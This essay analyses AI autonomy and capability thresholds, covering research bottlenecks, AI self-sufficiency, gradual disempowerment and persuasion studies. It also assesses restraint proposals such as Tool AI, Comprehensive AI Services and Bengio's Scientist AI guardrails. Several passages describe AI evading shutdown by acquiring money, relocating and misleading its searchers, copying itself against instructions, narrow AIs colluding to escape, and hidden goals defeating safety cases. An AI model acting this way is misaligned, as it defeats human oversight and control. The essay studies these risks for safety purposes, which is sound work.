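AI research is a special case. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now depend on human researchers, who take decades to raise and train. If AI could do all of their work, a company could add researchers by buying chips. AI Impacts notes that this feedback loop would begin once AI was good enough at developing AI, which might happen well before anyone considered it equal to people in general.

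Some people also expect humans to lose control of AI at about this threshold. People can stop using a tool that works badly, but a system that could do everything a person can, without supervision, could evade attempts to stop it by obtaining money, moving elsewhere and misleading the people looking for it. People might then be unable to correct the mistake of building it.

### How much the last human step matters

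Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do a share p of it instantly. The person still needs 100 × (1 − p) hours for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the AI's part is not instant but s times as fast as a person, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

| Share of the job AI does | Hours left for a person | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as a person |
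|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | 10 |

If a person must do one hour of a hundred-hour job, AI can't make the job more than 100 times faster, even if it does the rest instantly. Automating that last hour would remove the limit. This is the best argument for treating complete automation as a threshold, and it explains why someone might be unimpressed by a system that does 95% of a job.

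But if AI is only ten times as fast as a person, removing the last step raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 10, which hardly anyone would notice. How much the last step matters depends on how long the other steps take, and some of those may have nothing to do with thinking. For example, a two-year clinical trial still takes two years even if software designs it in a second.

The formula also assumes that the job stays the same, but the human part can grow because somebody has to check what the AI produces. Anthropic found that human code review became its new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

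### Complete automation without a human-like agent

Removing the last human step requires complete automation, but not necessarily human-like agency. Automatic lifts replaced human operators entirely, although a lift has no aims and can't do anything else an operator could do.

Research is harder to automate than a lift. The last steps left to humans might be choosing which question to pursue and deciding whether to believe a result. A company could give these steps to separate programs. One might propose questions, another rank them and a third run the experiments, and none would have to resemble a scientist. Together, they would act without human approval and might work towards a goal for months, so the system would have autonomy and a limited kind of agency. It would not need its own aims or the full range of human skills.

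Some jobs may require more of the abilities that people have. Someone who runs a business for years has to remember what customers said, learn from mistakes and change her plans. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, wrote in early 2026 that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at using long-term memory flexibly. She gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of a task that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. But researchers can test for each of these abilities without deciding whether a system is like a person.

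Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call AI research "automatable" when AI can make improvements as well as human researchers at the same cost. They add that companies might still employ people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. So AI may be able to do a job years before companies use it for that job.

AI could also have very large effects while people remain in charge. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, reported by The Decoder, people still direct the work, and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. By the arithmetic above, people would do between 0.1% and 1% of the work. If many companies were like this, economies would change drastically even though people still chose the goals.

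### Several thresholds instead of one

Critics of AGI as a milestone often contrast it with the atomic bomb. In 1945 the bomb clearly worked, and it had immediate effects. A company that declares it has built AGI can't point to anything comparable. Sun expects people to argue online about whether the system counts, while the world looks much the same as it did the day before. She notes that even electricity took decades to spread. Factories, hospitals and offices have to reorganise their work around a new technology, train people to use it and find out where it fails.

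The critics also distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. The same diagnostic model is more dangerous in a hospital that lets it prescribe drugs than in one where a doctor signs every prescription, and a definition of AGI based on the model alone leaves out that difference. This is a good objection to calling AGI an automatic turning point, but it doesn't show that people will keep power from capable systems. That depends on whether organizations that give these systems more power do better than their competitors.

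Another objection is that "better than people at everything" is only a rough proxy for the abilities that matter. The proxy was reasonable when AI was poor at nearly everything, but it gets worse as AI approaches those abilities, because AI may gain some well before others. Computers beat chess champions without a champion's judgment, and Go programs that could defeat champions had a blind spot that much weaker players later exploited. A model that can't run a vending machine might still be able to break into a bank, so a missing ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on it.

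Toner makes a related point about the word itself. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but has no clear edge once you are inside it. "AGI" was useful when every AI system was far from every definition. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so the word leads people to think they agree when they don't. Anyone who predicts a sudden change, she says, should name the event that will cause it. She suggests four:

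- AI research becomes fully automated, which might lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI becomes as adaptable as people, which might cause permanent mass unemployment.
- AI becomes self-sufficient and no longer needs people for energy or chips.
- AI becomes conscious or deserves moral consideration for another reason.

These could happen in different years or not at all. Only adaptability is defined by comparison with people, and it is just one ability.

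### A population that could survive without us

Cotra has worked out the idea of self-sufficiency in more detail. She defines a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first, the systems would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, build factories and find new materials when the old ones ran out.

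Self-sufficiency is a much sharper threshold than AGI, because two people who agreed on all the facts would be unlikely to disagree about whether the robots could keep the power on. Cotra admits that it would still be unclear whether AI had crossed the threshold while a few people remained in the process and nobody knew how easily machines could replace them. The threshold also depends on what people build, as well as what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations, even a brilliant model might fail soon after they died. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

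Cotra chose this threshold because she studies whether AI could take over the world. If AI systems killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would soon stop working. But she points out that they could take control earlier and force or persuade people to do the physical work, so she advises against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. The threshold also doesn't measure how AI affects jobs, elections or scientific research in the meantime.

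### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control without any such event. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to them. The paper quotes Critch and Russell, who describe competition pushing institutions to automate their own work and to prefer trading with other fully automated companies because these are faster.

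Suppose a bank takes two days to approve a loan because an employee reads each application, while its competitor's software takes a minute. The bank loses customers until it removes the employee from the process. Its suppliers then automate too, because the bank prefers to deal with software. People could gradually lose control this way even if every program did exactly what its owner asked and none resembled a person or wanted power.

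Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who counts autonomy as a dimension of agency, has a similar theory in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event makes it collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts all assume uninterrupted technical progress. This is a weakness because a long pause would give people time to respond, for example by requiring banks to keep employees who can overrule the software.

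Gradual disempowerment is a good argument against waiting for a single date, but it doesn't show that autonomy is unimportant. The bank removed its employee because she had to approve every loan, and removing her made its software more autonomous. The important measure is the share of decisions that machines make without people, which can rise for years before any machine could fully replace a person.

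### Persuasion by systems that only reply

Chatbots that only answer messages can change people's political views, which counts against the idea that AI's main effects depend on human-like agency. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that measured this effect. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

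Ordinary people with no special preparation moved opinions by 4.7 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

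In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI had very little autonomy in these experiments. People chose the topics, the strategy and the participants, and the AI wrote replies. But nobody approved each reply before it was sent, which may have mattered. The AI sent about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them. If an employee had to read every message first, the AI might lose some of its advantage, but we can't tell how much because the researchers changed speed and length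 together.

The effects also faded. At a follow-up after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign could still change an election if it reached people in the last week, or raise money if it asked for a donation immediately. But the participants were paid to have these conversations, and voters may ignore a chatbot.

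The professional fundraisers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A company with enough computers could use a language model to hold that many at once. To predict the effect of such a campaign, we would need to know how persuasive the model is, how many people will talk to it and how soon they will act. Knowing whether the model could do every part of a fundraiser's job would add little.

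### More code, but not as many releases

Software development provides a test of the bottleneck arithmetic. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined over 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or recorded sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

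The gains shrank at each later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many versions of their software. Code from an agent that works alone still needs human review before it becomes part of a project.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily more code can make up for a lack of human work at the next stage. Their figure for this, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which means not easily at all. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on both inputs, shows what this implies:

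output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human work stays at 1 and code rises from 1 to 2, output rises to 1.21. If code rises to 10, output rises to about 1.26, and even unlimited code would not raise it further.

This supports the argument that the last human steps hold back most of AI's impact. If software agents could also review the code and release the product, output might rise much faster. But not every bottleneck is a step in the developer's job. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Replacing the developer with an autonomous agent would not give customers more time to try apps.

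The study is limited as evidence about the economy because it doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and because the developers chose when to start using AI. Even so, the 180% figure alone would be very misleading about how much more software people received.

### Can AI research speed itself up yet?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they call for caution. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the actual speedup may be greater. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the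 company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

Faster research isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Each time round, the effect must be large enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. In their model, this happens if

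return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

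Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when any gain from AI was uncertain. Spread over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the staff overestimated their gain. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point.

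They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but stress that their data are very uncertain and that the gain per point is probably rising. Averaging over more than a year could also hide a faster recent increase. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The condition doesn't require human-like agency, or even complete automation. It could hold while people still did some of the research, though their part might become a bottleneck and weaken the feedback. Even after AI had replaced every researcher, the condition could fail if new ideas became too hard to find or experiments needed more computing power than the company had. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration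 is more likely in the near future than a broad one.

### Matching each impact to what predicts it

For each kind of impact, the table lists what a forecaster would need to measure and whether the impact requires a system that acts without a person's approval.

| Kind of impact | What to measure | Does it require autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by chat | Effect of each conversation, number of conversations, time until people act | Very little, though approving each reply would slow it down |
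| More output from a profession | Share of the work that still needs people, and whether customers want more | No, but human steps limit the gain |
| Complete replacement of workers | Steps that machines can't do or aren't allowed to do, and the cost of the rest | Yes, within the job |
| AI research that keeps accelerating | Research gained per unit of capability, returns to research, computing power | Not by definition, but human steps may hold it back |
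| Loss of control over a system | How often it acts against instructions, what it has access to, whether it can get around controls | Yes, whether people granted it or the system took it |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Share of decisions, income and tax revenue that still depends on people | Yes, spread across many systems |
| Survival of AI without people | Whether machines can maintain and rebuild their power supply, chips and robots | Yes, across whole industries |

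Measuring autonomy is useful for judging most of these impacts, but it has to be measured in a particular job or industry. Measuring how closely a system resembles a person would not replace any of the measurements in the middle column. Even for loss of control, where human-like agency seems most relevant, a system could copy itself to another company's computers against instructions even if it had no worries or feelings and couldn't run a vending machine.

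## What would more capable AI without more autonomy look like?

Suppose a hospital laboratory is looking for a new antibiotic. Its software could become far better at predicting which molecules kill bacteria while a chemist still chose the target, ordered every experiment and decided what to try on patients. The software would then be more capable but no more autonomous. Researchers have proposed several futures of this kind, which differ in what is withheld from the AI.

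### Tools with a feature missing

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. In *Engineering the future*, he says that nobody should build a system that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, at least for now, but that people should build many other kinds, which he calls tool AI. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is narrow and not very intelligent. A small language model is general but weak. AlphaGo is highly intelligent, but only at Go. Systems that combine two of the features are more useful and more dangerous, so they need more careful management.

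The laboratory could have a narrow program that predicted the behaviour of molecules better than any chemist, and a general model that answered questions about the results but couldn't act on them. It could also connect several such programs. Aguirre accepts that the combination might be both highly general and highly capable, as long as no single part comes close to AGI and people can follow how the parts work together.

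The chemist would make the important decisions. If a part acted by itself, its makers would have to guarantee limits on what it could do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes that AI will help them do the same for much longer ones.

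A narrow tool that only predicts how molecules behave can't notice that the laboratory has been growing the wrong strain of bacteria. Aguirre answers that people can supply what such tools lack. He writes that we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist because "we have those". The general question-answering model might also notice the wrong strain, but then the laboratory is relying on a system that is both general and intelligent, and that remains a tool only because it lacks autonomy.

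Aguirre admits that cures would take longer to find, and calls this a real downside. He replies that if AGI has benefits that tools can't provide, we can wait until it is safe and almost everyone will still receive them. The exceptions are the people who die while waiting. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and tools find the cure eight years later than AGI would have. In that time 800,000 people would die, which equals the expected deaths from an extra 0.01% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Someone who thinks that rushing to AGI adds much more risk than that should accept the delay for this disease. For a hundred such diseases, the equivalent risk would be 1%.

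Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger. He expects tool AI to displace many workers and to make scams and personalised persuasion more effective. He thinks society can probably manage these problems, at least while the tools are about as powerful as the best systems of 2025, when he wrote. That is a large qualification, because this approach would let the tools keep getting more capable.

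### A scenario to 2035, and a plateau nobody chose

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, commissioned a scenario in which the world takes roughly this path. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it and interviewed Aguirre and other specialists for it. In their Tool AI scenario, set in the years to 2035, developers concentrate on powerful systems that assist people and have limited agency. People use these systems to gain many of the benefits usually expected from AGI. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends, which give citizens some income that doesn't depend on wages.

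The institute offers the scenario for criticism and doesn't predict or endorse it. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a future like this, at least in the near term. A commenter on the announcement was surprised, because only one of 39 people in his own survey on the same forum had supported a ban on AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim stage that would leave open the option of building AGI once society was better prepared. They therefore support a delay, which requires some test for when to end it. The laboratory, for instance, would need to know what a system must demonstrate before being allowed to order experiments by itself.

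The same world could come about because agents don't work well. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, developers run short of good training data and agents keep losing track of long tasks. Companies turn to small, cheap models for particular jobs. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses against their own, and by 2029 most people regard AI as one more tool. In this scenario, progress levels off by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and the growing share of Anthropic's research done by Claude, both reported in September 2026, are evidence against this. A world of tools now looks more likely to come from a decision to restrict agents than from their failure.

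### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "Comprehensive AI Services" in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that can do everything. Companies develop AI to perform tasks, and he thought they could keep doing so until AI services covered every task people wanted done, including the development of new services. Together the services would be general, but each would do a bounded job with limited time and resources.

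In the laboratory, one service would search the research literature, another would propose molecules, a third would predict which were toxic, and a fourth would plan the experiments. Each would deliver its result and stop. If the chemist needed a new tool, such as one that predicts how quickly bacteria become resistant, she could ask another service to build it. The system would become more capable as services were improved and added, and people would choose the tasks and decide how to combine the services.

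However, connected services may behave like one agent, just as separate programs could together automate research. In the laboratory, this would happen if the molecule service sent its designs straight to the planning service, a robot carried out the plans, and the results went back to the molecule service. The goal of finding an antibiotic would then exist in the connections between the services rather than in any one of them.

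Services could also cooperate against people's interests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests limiting each narrow AI to a field that excludes skills useful for escape, such as persuasion and hacking. Even if such an AI were superhuman in its field, it couldn't escape by itself. But if narrow AIs have goals of their own, those with complementary skills may achieve them more easily by colluding. Copies of the same system are a particular worry because they may share goals.

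Drexler argued that developers could make collusion difficult by using systems with different training, information and objectives, and by not letting them remember earlier exchanges. This is a good reply to the worry about secret cooperation, but it doesn't help with the laboratory's loop, in which every service does exactly what its makers intended. To prevent the loop, the laboratory has to control the connections between services, for example by requiring the chemist's signature before any plan reaches the robot.

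### People as supervisors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a less planned route in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. During the Industrial Revolution, many people moved from physical work to operating and monitoring machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift, with people spending more and more of their work telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

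In this future, a chemist might spend little time on chemistry. She would specify what an antibiotic had to do, limit what the software could order, and investigate unusual results. The software could keep improving, but its power would depend on the permissions she and the hospital gave it.

Even if she is formally in charge, she would struggle to supervise a system that works much faster than she does. If it proposes 2,000 molecules a day and she needs ten minutes to examine each one, she can examine 48 in an eight-hour day. If 1% of the molecules have a dangerous flaw, she would miss almost all 20 of them, and she has about a 62% chance of seeing none (0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62).

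Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control a system without checking every output. Engineers already use automatic monitoring, audits, cut-offs that stop a system when something goes wrong, and rules that give a program access only to what its job requires. The hospital could keep its robot away from certain chemicals, and a second program could select the 48 molecules that most need examination. These measures help, but the chemist would then see only what the second program selects, so the hospital would have to know how often that program misses a dangerous molecule.

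### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the most technical of these proposals. LawZero treats agency as a combination of affordances, goals and intelligence, and wants to limit the first two while intelligence grows. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The developers first sort the training data into two types. They record measurements, proven theorems and the results of computer programs as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said, with the source and date. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The system learns as a fact that the society made this claim, but must work out from the rest of its evidence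 whether the claim is true.

It answers by looking for explanations of what it has observed. Suppose ten websites say that a herb cures an infection. If the herb works, there is an 80% chance that ten such pages would exist. If it doesn't, there is still a 40% chance, because the seller pays people to write them. If the chance that a herb like this works was 10% before anyone saw the pages, Bayes' rule gives

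P(works | pages) = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

A language model trained only to continue such pages would learn to write that the herb works. Scientist AI should learn to answer "18%".

A component called the Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It can answer at once or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that would help settle the question. If the chemist asks whether a molecule will kill a certain bacterium, the Explainer might propose "the molecule blocks the enzyme that builds the cell wall". The Predictor might give that statement a probability of 60%, and estimate a 90% chance that the molecule will kill the bacterium if the statement is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The answer is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. The chemist can read the proposed explanation and test it. Unlike an ordinary trace,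 the explanation is supposed to determine the answer through the probabilities attached to it.

### Predicting the match without throwing it

A good predictor might still have a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict his team's results. He can be right every time by predicting defeat and playing badly. A system rewarded when its published predictions came true might likewise learn to make them come true.

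LawZero's remedy is a training rule called consequence-invariance. The developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. They also can't test several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that would reward interference too. If asked, the Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers.

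Bengio and colleagues explain the mathematics with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. A predictor with the goal of getting the counter to +5 could forecast "right" whenever the counter was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. In their set-up, left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes right at +3 must push left at −3, which takes the counter away from +5. But a predictor that pushed the counter towards zero from both sides would also be consequence-invariant, because its behaviour is symmetrical. The condition therefore rules out many hidden goals but not all. Bengio and colleagues require it only of the training process, since a predictor that makes lopsided mistakes will fail the condition even if it has no goal.

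Publishing a forecast can make it come true. If the Predictor forecasts that an antibiotic will run out, hospitals may hoard it and cause the shortage. Supplies may last if it forecasts that they will, so either forecast would be accurate once published. In LawZero's design, the scaffold chooses between them using a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. The choice is therefore made in ordinary software rather than in the Predictor, and someone has to take responsibility for it.

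### The guardrail and its arithmetic

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and then a 30% chance that giving the user this estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

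The formal version compares odds, p ÷ (1 − p), on a logarithmic scale:

added risk = log(odds of harm if released) − log(odds of harm if withheld)

If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from about 0.01 to 0.43. Comparing odds this way makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail also assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, withholding the answer could hurt the patient.

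The same method could control another company's AI agent. The scaffold would get an estimate of how likely each proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit. Since "harm" is hard to define, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes blocking an action if it is too likely to break the safety rule under any plausible reading of it.

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with a risk of up to 0.1%, and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions at that limit. The chance that at least one causes harm is

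1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk at 1%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower. A person who asked for only ten actions at the original limit would also face a total risk of about 1%. So the more a system does unsupervised, the stricter its guardrail has to be to keep the overall risk the same.

The total risk changes if the actions aren't independent. It could be as low as 0.1% if a shared fault would make all 1,000 go wrong together, or as high as 100% if each action caused harm only when the others didn't. Actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, the answers to twenty innocent-looking questions could combine into a recipe for the toxin.

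Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. They set one limit for each answer and another for the whole period of use, and say that meeting the first doesn't guarantee meeting the second. One of their suggestions is a risk budget, in which every release uses up part of a fixed total. This would work only if the Predictor took earlier answers into account when estimating the next one's risk. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the scaffold would have to supply them.

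### The 2026 safety case

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the paper in July as a formal safety case, meaning an argument that a system is safe under stated conditions. It concerns one danger, that training produces a Predictor whose answers lead to serious harm even with the guardrail in place. The main result is an upper limit:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

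If we group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot, with the Predictor as its guardrail, that gradually makes 100 healthy users ill. The Predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 important messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

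That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If one predictor in 100 had a single flaw that made it underrate this type of harm, that flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be 1%. A hidden goal would be such a flaw. Bengio and colleagues call their number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence R has to be small for some other reason. They argue that it is small but haven't proved it for any particular danger.

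C matters just as much. Excellent predictors are also extremely rare among untrained networks, but training finds them because it rewards good predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in their training rewards danger, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained to get results. But if pursuing goals internally helped a network predict, training for accuracy might favour networks that do so, and nobody can yet calculate C to find out. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

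The Predictor might also contain information that it never puts into words. The design makes this harder because the Explainer has to state its reasons, and training penalizes explanations that don't fit the Predictor's other probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, but they reply that a concealed plan would still require a long series of wrong answers about harm, which brings the argument back to C and R.

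The case also assumes that the sorting of data into facts and claims works, that nobody chose the data to produce harmful predictions, and that people choose a suitable definition of harm. The paper specifies what the sorting should achieve but gives no finished method. It measures safety against the best conclusions one could draw from the data, so if nothing in the data suggests that a new molecule is poisonous, even a perfectly honest Predictor won't warn the chemist.

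Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of that kind, deliberate misuse, attempts to trick the system with hostile questions, and interacting Predictors. They also exclude agents built on top of the Predictor, which is an important gap because Bengio now hopes to build such agents. LawZero calls its result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case would be most useful now as a list of things to test. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio said LawZero planned to train small models by his method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size.

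### When a person supplies the goal

Someone with bad goals can still use a system that has no goals of its own. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power now seems to him more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. A guardrail can block requests for help making a toxin, but whoever controls the software can remove the guardrail.

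Comprehensive AI Services might even make some misuse easier. A person who wanted the toxin could ask one service for a molecule, another for a way to make it and a third for suppliers, and no single service would receive the whole plan. To detect this, someone would have to compare requests across services, which would reduce customers' privacy and give whoever did so a good deal of power.

Aguirre would restrict the public release of the most powerful models, because users can usually remove the models' safety measures. In another ending to CFG's scenario, a company publishes a capable model but withholds the software that turns it into a reliable agent. Enthusiasts write their own version, a research group later removes the model's safeguards, and criminals use the result to attack businesses and local governments. Releasing a model only as a tool is therefore a weak restriction if outsiders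 can write that software themselves. Keeping the model private is a stronger restriction, but it leaves more power with the company, which Aguirre also considers a danger. He suggests public or non-profit development, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

### What each path restricts

| Path | Main restriction | Where capability can grow | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
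| Tool AI | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Systems that lack at least one of the three | Important decisions |
| Foresight Institute's scenario | Agency | Systems that assist people | Deciding what to do with the results |
| Comprehensive AI Services | The scope, time and resources of each task | Each service, and the number of services | Choosing tasks and connecting services |
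| AI as normal technology | Permissions | Methods and products, with slower adoption | Specifying and supervising the work |
| Scientist AI | The Predictor's goals and its tools | Explanation and prediction | Defining harm and setting the limits |

The restrictions protect against different failures. If the laboratory's software had a hidden goal, any promise that it had no goals would be false, but limited permissions would still reduce the damage it could do. If the software had no goals but was wrong about a molecule, the chemist might catch the error before signing off. A program that could only do chemistry couldn't break into the hospital's records, whatever its goals and permissions were. The laboratory could combine these protections by giving narrow services few permissions and having a Predictor check their plans.

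They also differ in how easily someone can undo them. A developer would probably have to train a new model to make a narrow program general. Giving a Predictor lasting goals of its own would require changing how it is trained. But the hospital could stop requiring the chemist's signature in an afternoon by changing a setting.

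## Can autonomy be held back while capability grows?

A program that recommends an action can share nearly all its code with a program that takes it. Holden Karnofsky called the first a tool and the second an agent. Both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure. The tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can leave out the code that carries out the action. The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks they will add it before long.

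### Why people would switch to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people are slow and that, by Amdahl's law, waiting for them takes up a larger share of the total time as software gets faster. If a program takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes one minute to approve it, skipping the approval saves 10% of the time. If a better program prepares the order in one second, skipping the approval saves 98%.

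People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people chose among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing people made mistakes, sometimes by just clicking the wrong square.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, repeat the argument and add that customers want results. A tool sends an email when told to, but the company using it wants happier customers. They conclude that economic incentives drive the move to agents "rather than deliberate choice". But people still choose how to respond to incentives, and incentives differ between industries. Waiting a day for approval would ruin a firm that trades shares in microseconds, but it adds only about 0.1% to a two-year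 clinical trial. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Learning by choosing what to try

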